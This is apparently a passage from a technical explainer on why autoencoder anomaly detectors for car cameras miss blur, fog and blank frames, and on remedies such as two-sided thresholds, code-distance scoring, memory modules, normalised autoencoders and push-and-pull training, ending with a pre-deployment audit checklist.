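| 16 | 0.675 | 0.564 | 0.859 | 0.826 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.613 | 0.708 | 0.794 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.594 | 0.366 | 0.728 |

A narrower code helped considerably on the X-rays, where a code of four numbers worked best. But on the Brain Tumor scans, four numbers did much worse than 32, and a single number reversed the ranking. Cai, Chen and Cheng chose the best widths from the test results, a practice they call undesirable. *MedIAnomaly* (2024), a comparison of methods for medical images, also describes the width as the most effective control, but describes setting it without test results as an unsolved problem.

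Their reasoning also assumes that an abnormal image is a healthy one with something added, such as a tumour. This fits an obstacle or raindrops on the lens, but blur, fog and a lens cap remove information. A code large enough to represent every normal road image is therefore large enough to represent these images too. Narrowing the code can make the problem worse, because the network then reconstructs less of the detail in normal images, which raises their errors.

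A narrow code doesn't rule out the failures that Bouman and Heskes found, since their networks had codes of only one or two numbers. Small obstacles also remain hard to detect.

Yong and Brintrup question whether a bottleneck is necessary. They compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that had wider codes, skip connections (links that carry the encoder's outputs directly to the decoder) or both. Adding both raised a standard autoencoder's AUROC from 0.686 to 0.820 with CIFAR-10 as normal and house numbers as abnormal, but lowered it from 0.986 to 0.858 with clothing as normal and digits as abnormal. Most of the networks without a bottleneck still detected anomalies fairly well, so they had not learned to copy everything. Yong and Brintrup suggest that the networks' nonlinearity and the training procedure prevented such copying.

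Their image networks made only 20 passes through the training data, though, and You and colleagues saw detection get worse only after a period of training. Yoon and colleagues did find near-perfect copying in a small autoencoder whose inputs had two numbers and whose code had three. A wide code therefore makes copying possible but not certain. *ShortcutBreaker* (2025) still treats copying as an unsolved problem for networks that cover many kinds of object.

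### An alarm for unusually low errors

If blank or blurred frames have unusually low errors, the monitor could flag low errors as well as high ones. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, propose a similar test for probability densities, arguing that normal inputs should have typical densities, which need not be the highest. The same reasoning applies to reconstruction error. Every real frame contains some sensor noise and fine detail that a narrow code cannot record, so an error close to zero is suspicious.

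A two-sided threshold raises an alarm if the error is below $\tau_{\text{low}}$ or above $\tau_{\text{high}}$. To keep the false alarm rate at 1%, an engineer can allow 0.5% on each side. For SelfOracle's gamma distribution, which has a mean of 0.038, the thresholds would be about 0.018 and 0.068. An error of 0.004, about a ninth of the mean, would set off the alarm, but an error of 0.019, half the mean, would not.

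Using two thresholds makes high errors only slightly harder to flag, since the one-sided threshold was already 0.065. But if the engineer reads the thresholds directly off the calibration errors, the calibration set needs at least 199 errors instead of 99.

How much this helps depends on how strongly the ranking is reversed. The table gives the estimated share of abnormal images that a two-sided alarm would flag at a false alarm rate of 1%. The estimates assume that the scores of normal and abnormal images follow Gaussian distributions with the same spread, so they are only illustrative.

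| Abnormal images and network | AUROC | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform grey, Yoon and colleagues' autoencoder | 0.006 | 84% |
| Strongest blur, VAE | 0.035 | 50% |
| Lightest blur, VAE | 0.355 | 2% |
| Strongest blur, plain autoencoder | 0.572 | 1.3% |

A one-sided alarm would flag almost none of the images in the first two rows. The lower threshold therefore helps detect a covered lens or severe blur if the network rebuilds only coarse structure. It doesn't help if the network copies its input, because copied images have ordinary errors.

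Havtorn and colleagues object that the typicality test needs a batch of images of the same kind, which limits its practical use. After a lasting shift, a camera's successive frames are close to such a batch. If the shift lowers the score instead of raising it, averaging over frames makes a one-sided alarm more likely to miss the shift but a two-sided alarm more likely to detect it.

A lower threshold also causes new false alarms, because some harmless scenes are plain, such as an empty tunnel or the back of a white lorry. The VAE's error on sharp frames from one of Yamaç and colleagues' video collections was less than half its error on sharp frames from another. The calibration images therefore need to include plain scenes, which pushes the lower threshold down and leaves more mild blur undetected.

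Two changes can also cancel out each other's effect on the error. Suppose a normal frame has an error of 0.0040, fog reduces this to 0.0004, and the camera raises its gain in the dark, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.06. The noise adds about 0.0036 to the error, which brings it back to 0.0040. Something similar may have happened with the most degraded underwater images, which lose contrast but also have unusual colours. The VAE rebuilt them at 29.0 decibels on average, compared with 29.6 for the clean photographs, and its AUROC was 0.525.

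## Changes to training and scoring that reduce these failures

If the autoencoder rebuilds an abnormal image about as well as a normal one, lowering the error threshold to catch the abnormal image will also flag normal images. The engineer instead needs a score that uses more than pixel error, or a network that rebuilds fewer abnormal images well. Changing the score is easier because it works with an autoencoder that is already trained. Changing the network or its training can achieve more, but may also raise the error on normal images.

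### Scoring the code as well as the image

In the earlier two-pixel example, an autoencoder trained on images with a brightness between 0.4 and 0.6 rebuilt (0.95, 0.95) exactly. The pixel error was zero, but the code was 0.95, well outside the range of the training codes. Denouden and colleagues therefore add a second term to the score, the Mahalanobis distance between an image's code $z$ and the training codes:

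$$D_M(z) = \sqrt{(z-m)^\top S^{-1}(z-m)}.$$

Here $m$ is the mean training code and $S$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each number in the code varies and how the numbers vary together. For a code with a single number, $D_M$ is the number of standard deviations from the mean. If the brightness codes have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the code 0.95 has a distance of 9.

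When a code has two numbers, the correlation between them also matters. Suppose both have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. The codes (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1.05 and 3.16. The second is larger because one number is above its mean while the other is below.

The combined score is

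$$\frac{D_M(z)}{\sigma_D} + \frac{E(x)}{\sigma_E},$$

where $\sigma_D$ and $\sigma_E$ are the standard deviations of the two terms on normal validation images. Dividing by them stops either term from dominating, and requires no abnormal images.

Denouden and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder on each handwritten digit and treated the other nine digits as abnormal. They compared the combined score with the pixel error alone, at the code width where the pixel error alone worked best. The combined score had a higher AUROC for eight of the ten digits, with the largest gain for the 8s, from 0.778 to 0.836. For the 5s, however, the AUROC fell from 0.920 to 0.802.

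The code distance helped more when the code was fairly wide. With 64 numbers, it raised the AUROC for the 2s from 0.696 to 0.937. But with 798 numbers, the combined score was 0.599, worse than the 0.652 for pixel error alone. This may be because $S^{-1}$ gives very large weight to directions in which the training codes barely vary, so small errors in estimating $S$ have a large effect.

Using one mean and covariance also assumes that the codes form a single group. If the training drives took place at noon and midnight, the codes may form two separate groups, and the code for a dusk image could fall near the overall mean, with a distance close to zero. Denouden and colleagues tested only one normal class at a time and left autoencoders with several normal classes to future work.

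Bouman and Heskes object more generally that distances and densities among the codes are not always reliable, because anomalies can share codes with normal data. An encoder discards most of the image, so many different images have the same code. If the decoder outputs a normal image for an anomaly's code, the pixel error is high and the combined score still works. The score fails when the pixel error is low as well. For example, their mixture of a 0 and a 1 had a code on the border between the two digits and a very low error. A small obstacle on the road might also barely change either term.

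Zhou gives a theoretical reason for checking the code: the reconstruction error is a valid measure of unfamiliarity only if the code lies in the region that normal images occupy. Zhou's normalised distance deals with a separate problem, the low errors of inputs with small values:

$$d_N(x,x') = \frac{\|x-x'\|}{\|x\|}.$$

Darkening an image and its reconstruction by the same factor leaves $d_N$ unchanged.

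Zhou tested this on a classifier's features, with CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) as the normal data. Replacing the ordinary distance with the normalised one raised the AUROC from 0.367 to 0.986 on one set of unfamiliar photographs and from 0.075 to 0.981 on another. The gains were this large because classifiers tend to produce smaller features for unfamiliar images. A camera monitor would probably gain less, because unfamiliar images don't consistently have smaller pixel values. For example, fog can make a dark scene brighter. Normalising also doesn't help when the network copies an image exactly, because the error is zero either way.

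### Rebuilding only from stored patterns

A more direct approach is to keep abnormal codes away from the decoder. Gong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly*, gave an autoencoder a memory of $N$ stored codes, which it learns during training and which then stay fixed. It processes each image as follows:

1. The encoder turns the image into a code.
2. The memory gives each stored code a weight that depends on its similarity to the new code. The weights add up to one.
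3. It sets weights below a cut-off to zero and rescales the others.
4. The decoder receives the weighted average of the remaining stored codes, and never the image's own code.

The weights are proportional to $e^{s}$, where $s$ is the cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1. With four stored codes and similarities of 0.9, 0.8, −0.5 and −0.6, the weights are 0.42, 0.38, 0.10 and 0.09. A cut-off of 0.25 removes the last two, and rescaling the first two to sum to 1 gives 0.525 and 0.475. Without a cut-off, the network could still rebuild some anomalies from a mixture of many stored codes.

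When Gong and colleagues trained this network on images of the digit 5 and gave it a 9, it output a 5 with a shape similar to the 9. The table compares the network's average AUROC with that of a plain autoencoder of similar size. The last three rows are for surveillance videos in which vehicles, fights and chases count as abnormal.

| Normal data | Plain autoencoder | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, one class at a time | 0.962 | 0.975 |
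| CIFAR-10 photographs, one class at a time | 0.571 | 0.609 |
| UCSD-Ped2 | 0.917 | 0.941 |
| CUHK Avenue | 0.810 | 0.833 |
| ShanghaiTech | 0.697 | 0.712 |

The memory improved results every time, but only slightly. On UCSD-Ped2, a plain autoencoder with a penalty that pushes most numbers in the code towards zero reached 0.929, which is about half of the gain without a memory. The memory adds only about 0.4 milliseconds of computation per frame.

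The memory also makes reconstructions of normal images less accurate. Yoon and colleagues point out that it limits how well the network generalises to new normal images, and Bouman and Heskes describe the loss of reconstruction ability as severe. A harmless but unusual bend in the road may not match any mixture of stored patterns, and frames like this raise the threshold. The AUROCs above already reflect this loss of accuracy, but they were measured on fixed-camera footage and small images, and a camera on a moving car records far more varied scenes.

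In the video version, each stored code describes only a small part of the scene, so the network may still rebuild an unusual arrangement of familiar parts.

### Raising the error on images the network rebuilds too well

Ordinary training never raises the error on any image. The normalised autoencoder of Yoon and colleagues does, by turning the error into a probability density:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{\Omega}\,e^{-E(x)/T}.$$

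The constant $\Omega$ makes the total probability equal one, and the temperature $T$ sets how quickly the density falls as the error grows. The error acts as an energy, because in physics a state's energy determines its probability in the same way. With $T = 0.01$, an image with an error of 0.01 has about 20 times the density of one with an error of 0.04.

Training makes the normal images as probable as possible, which also means raising the errors of other images. The network can't do this for every possible image, so it generates examples of the images it currently rebuilds well. One training step goes like this:

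1. Take a batch of normal images and calculate their errors.
2. Pick random codes and move each one in small steps towards codes whose decoded images have low errors, adding some noise at every step.
3. Decode the results and make similar small steps on the pixels themselves.
4. Adjust the weights to lower the average error on the normal images and raise it on the generated ones.

Each pixel step in the third stage has the form

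$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \frac{\lambda}{T}\nabla_x E(x_t) + \sigma\epsilon_t,$$

where $\nabla_x E$ is the direction in which the error rises fastest, $\epsilon_t$ is random noise, and $\lambda$ and $\sigma$ set the size of the two movements. This is called Langevin sampling. The weight update in the fourth stage follows the difference between two averages,

$$\frac{1}{T}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{normal}}\big[\nabla_\theta E(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\big[\nabla_\theta E(x)\big]\Big),$$

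where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The two averages cancel once the generated images have the same distribution as the normal ones.

For example, if the network reconstructs (0.95, 0.95) perfectly, that image has a high density, so sampling should eventually produce a similar one. The update then raises the reconstruction error of that sample.

Accurate sampling could take an enormous number of steps, and the network needs new samples at every update. Yoon and colleagues tried several shortcuts. Contrastive divergence, which starts from training images and takes a few steps, produces only images close to the training data, so it misses low-error regions further away. Continuing from the previous update's samples can leave them bunched in a few regions. Restarting some of them from random noise prevents the bunching, but the learned density was still inaccurate. Starting from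 the decoder's own outputs, as in the steps above, worked much better because images with low errors tend to lie near the learned range.

Almost all of the improvement came from the choice of starting point for sampling. In the test that leaves out one digit at a time, the plain autoencoder had an average AUROC of 0.677. The normalised version had 0.679 with contrastive divergence, 0.682 when it continued from earlier samples, and 0.955 when it started from decoder outputs. When the left-out digit was 1, AUROC rose from 0.131 with the plain autoencoder to 0.919 with the best version.

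The results for small photographs were also good. The table gives the AUROC for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on small versions of images from the larger ImageNet collection.

| Abnormal images | Plain, CIFAR-10 | Normalised, CIFAR-10 | Plain, ImageNet | Normalised, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform grey | 0.006 | 0.963 | 0.005 | 0.966 |
| House numbers | 0.175 | 0.920 | 0.102 | 0.985 |
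| Portraits | 0.655 | 0.887 | 0.325 | 0.949 |
| Clothing | 0.650 | 0.819 | 0.915 | 0.994 |

These improvements are large, but the alarm could still catch only a modest share of images. If the scores follow Gaussian distributions with equal spread, a one-sided alarm with a 1% false alarm rate on the normalised network trained on CIFAR-10 would catch about 58% of the grey images and 37% of the house numbers. A two-sided alarm on the plain network would catch about 84% of the grey images and 10% of the house numbers. Adding a lower threshold may therefore work better than retraining for detecting a covered lens, but it would catch far fewer house numbers.

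The photographs were only 32 by 32 pixels, and these tests did not include blur or fog. Yoon and colleagues also used a separate set of unusual images to choose the network's settings. Training on photographs gave decent results only if the network was first trained as an ordinary autoencoder. The training also needed an extra penalty to keep the errors on generated images from growing without limit.

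*Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*, published in October 2025 by physicists at CERN's CMS experiment, examines this instability using simulated sprays of particles, each described by eight numbers. The training loss is the average error on normal data minus the average error on generated data, so the network can keep lowering the loss by increasing the error on generated data. Eventually both averages grew out of control.

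The physicists then changed the loss to penalise any difference between the two averages, in either direction. This made training stable, and the AUROC rose at first. After about 4,000 passes through the data, it began to fall, even though the two averages remained equal. The network had started to give low errors across a larger region than the normal data occupied, which could not be detected from the average error.

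They solved this by comparing the data points themselves, using the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest average distance that the generated points would have to move to match the normal ones. If the normal points are 0.4 and 0.6 and the generated points are 0.4 and 0.9, one point stays put and the other moves by 0.3, so the distance is 0.15. Training the network to minimise this distance was stable, and detection was at least as good as with the earlier versions. The distance was lowest when detection was best, so the physicists could decide when to stop training without using any abnormal data.

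Calculating the distance took about 90% of the time for each batch and could make training up to ten times slower, but the finished monitor runs as fast as a plain autoencoder. The number of pixels is a bigger obstacle for cameras. The error in the estimated distance shrinks only as $n^{-1/d}$, where $n$ is the number of samples and $d$ is here the number of values in each input. Halving this error takes $2^d$ times as many samples, which is 256 times for eight values and over a million times for twenty, and an image has thousands of values. The paper suggests an approximation that avoids this problem by averaging the distances along many single directions, but its experiments use only the eight-number data.

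### Training on altered images

Instead of generating samples, an engineer can make abnormal images by altering normal ones. Bouman and Heskes describe work from 2021 and 2024 in which Astrid and colleagues add noise to normal images and train the network to output the originals. An altered image, called a pseudo-anomaly, should then have a high error because the network removes the alteration. The results on standard tests were promising, but Bouman and Heskes note that Astrid and colleagues did not measure how much of the improvement came from reconstructing fewer images far from the training data.

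Training an autoencoder to remove noise does not fix the other failures. Yoon and colleagues tested a denoising autoencoder on CIFAR-10, and its AUROC was 0.001 for uniform grey images and 0.175 for house numbers, no better than the plain autoencoder's.

Yamaç and colleagues add a term that explicitly penalises copying. Let $x$ be a normal image, $\tilde x$ an altered version and $y$ the network's output when it receives $\tilde x$. Their push-and-pull loss is

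$$L_{PP} = d(y, x) + \max\big(0,\; a\,d(\tilde x, x) - d(y,\tilde x)\big),$$

where $d$ is a distance, such as the ordinary straight-line distance, and $a$ is a positive number. The first term pulls the output towards the normal image. The second pushes it away from the altered one until the gap between them is at least $a$ times the size of the alteration, so stronger alterations require a larger gap. The full training objective also contains the usual reconstruction error on unaltered images, which keeps the network from neglecting them, and sometimes a penalty that encourages sparse codes.

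Suppose the alteration has size 1 and $a = 1$. If the network copies the altered image, the pull and push terms are both 1, for a total of 2. If it outputs the normal image, both terms are zero. With $a = 2$, outputting the normal image gives a push term of 1, but moving the output further from the altered image would raise the pull term by at least as much as it lowered the push term. In the experiments, performance levelled off once $a$ reached 2 or 3. With $a = 0$, only the pull term remains and the method is ordinary denoising.

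For the degradation test, Yamaç and colleagues trained on artificial blur, sensor noise, resizing and JPEG compression. The table gives the average AUROC for the plain autoencoder, one of the same size trained with push and pull, and one about twice as large that applies push and pull a second time, to the codes.

| Degradation | Test sets | Plain | Push and pull | Push and pull, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
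| Added noise | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Blur | 7 | 0.568 | 0.889 | 0.903 |
| Rain | 5 | 0.440 | 0.946 | 0.958 |
| Underwater | 3 | 0.295 | 0.967 | 0.985 |
| All | 16 | 0.504 | 0.929 | 0.941 |

This is the best evidence so far that training can correct the reversed scores on blurred images. The push-and-pull network's reconstructions averaged 43.4 decibels on the clean video frames and 30.5 on the most blurred ones, so its squared error was about twenty times higher on the blurred frames. It evidently changed those frames instead of copying them. Its squared error on the clean frames was about ninety times the plain autoencoder's, but a typical pixel was still off by less than two brightness levels out of 255.

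The rain and underwater results are impressive because neither condition was among the alterations used in training. But the normal images in those tests were unrelated high-resolution photographs, so a network that had learned to undo resizing and compression may have been reacting partly to lower image quality. A fairer test would compare wet and dry footage of the same road from the same camera.

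It is also unclear how much the push term contributes. When Yamaç and colleagues trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7, the AUROC was 0.893 for the plain autoencoder, 0.895 for denoising and 0.897 for push and pull. Adding a second stage raised the push and pull result to 0.909 but did not improve the other two. The improvement on photographs could therefore be due mostly to the choice of alterations.

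The second stage helps only when the first leaves errors to correct. It raised the AUROC from 0.722 to 0.816 when the normal digits were 0, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 9, but only from 0.921 to 0.922 when they were 1, 2, 5, 7 and 8.

Unfamiliar objects are much harder to detect than degraded images. On CIFAR-10, with one kind of object treated as normal and the other nine as abnormal, push and pull averaged an AUROC of 0.713, or 0.717 with the second stage. The best earlier method in the comparison averaged 0.696. Under the same Gaussian assumption, an AUROC of 0.713 corresponds to catching about 6% of abnormal images at a false alarm rate of 1%, whereas 0.929 corresponds to about 40%. Yamaç and colleagues also used some abnormal images to choose which version of each network to keep, which an engineer with only normal footage could not do.

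The method's mathematical guarantee has the same limitation. If the push term for an altered image is at most $\varepsilon$, rearranging the loss gives

$$d(y,\tilde x) \ge a\,d(\tilde x,x) - \varepsilon,$$

so the network cannot have copied that image. With $a = 1$, an alteration of size 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the distance between the altered image and its reconstruction is at least 0.8. But this holds only for alterations that the engineer sampled during training. A network that has learned to remove blur and noise has no guarantee of a high error on a fallen tree. The normalised autoencoder has a possible advantage here, since it searches for its own weak spots, but only if the sampling finds them.

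### An audit before deployment

None of these changes removes every failure, so an engineer should test the finished monitor whichever one it uses. The network, threshold and averaging window must be final before the test starts, because using the test images to choose them would make the results too optimistic.

1. **Normal drives.** Run the monitor on drives from new days and routes, and count separate alarms per hour. Include tunnels, empty roads and other plain scenes, especially if the monitor has a lower threshold.

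2. **Held-out shifts.** Test rain, snow, fog, darkness and a remounted camera, and report each one separately. A condition counts as held out only if it played no part in training or in choosing the settings. If the network trained on artificial blur, for example, the audit needs real motion blur and also conditions that have nothing to do with blur. Record the detection delay as well as the share of drives that set off the alarm. If all of 30 independent rainy drives do so, the engineer can be 95% confident that the monitor catches at least about 90% of similar drives. Thousands of frames from one drive would not justify the same confidence.

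3. **Blank and blurred frames.** Cover the lens, then try uniform images from black to white. Next, blur a set of normal frames by increasing amounts and compare each one with its own sharp version, so that differences in content can't affect the result. If the error falls as the blur gets stronger, the monitor needs a lower threshold, different training or a separate check for sharpness. The engineer should repeat this with added noise, which can mask the effect of blur.

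4. **Low errors far from the data.** Decode a broad sample of codes, including some outside the range of the training codes, and pass the resulting images through the autoencoder. For those with errors below the alarm threshold, find the most similar training images and look at both. Some will be harmless variations, like the diagonal 1 that Bouman and Heskes found. An image that resembles nothing in the training data is a blind spot, and belongs in the developers' internal test set.

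If the engineer changes the monitor to fix a failure, the condition that revealed it no longer counts as held out, so the next audit needs a new held-out condition. Retraining also requires a new audit, even with the same data and settings, because blind spots like those that Bouman and Heskes found can appear and disappear during training.
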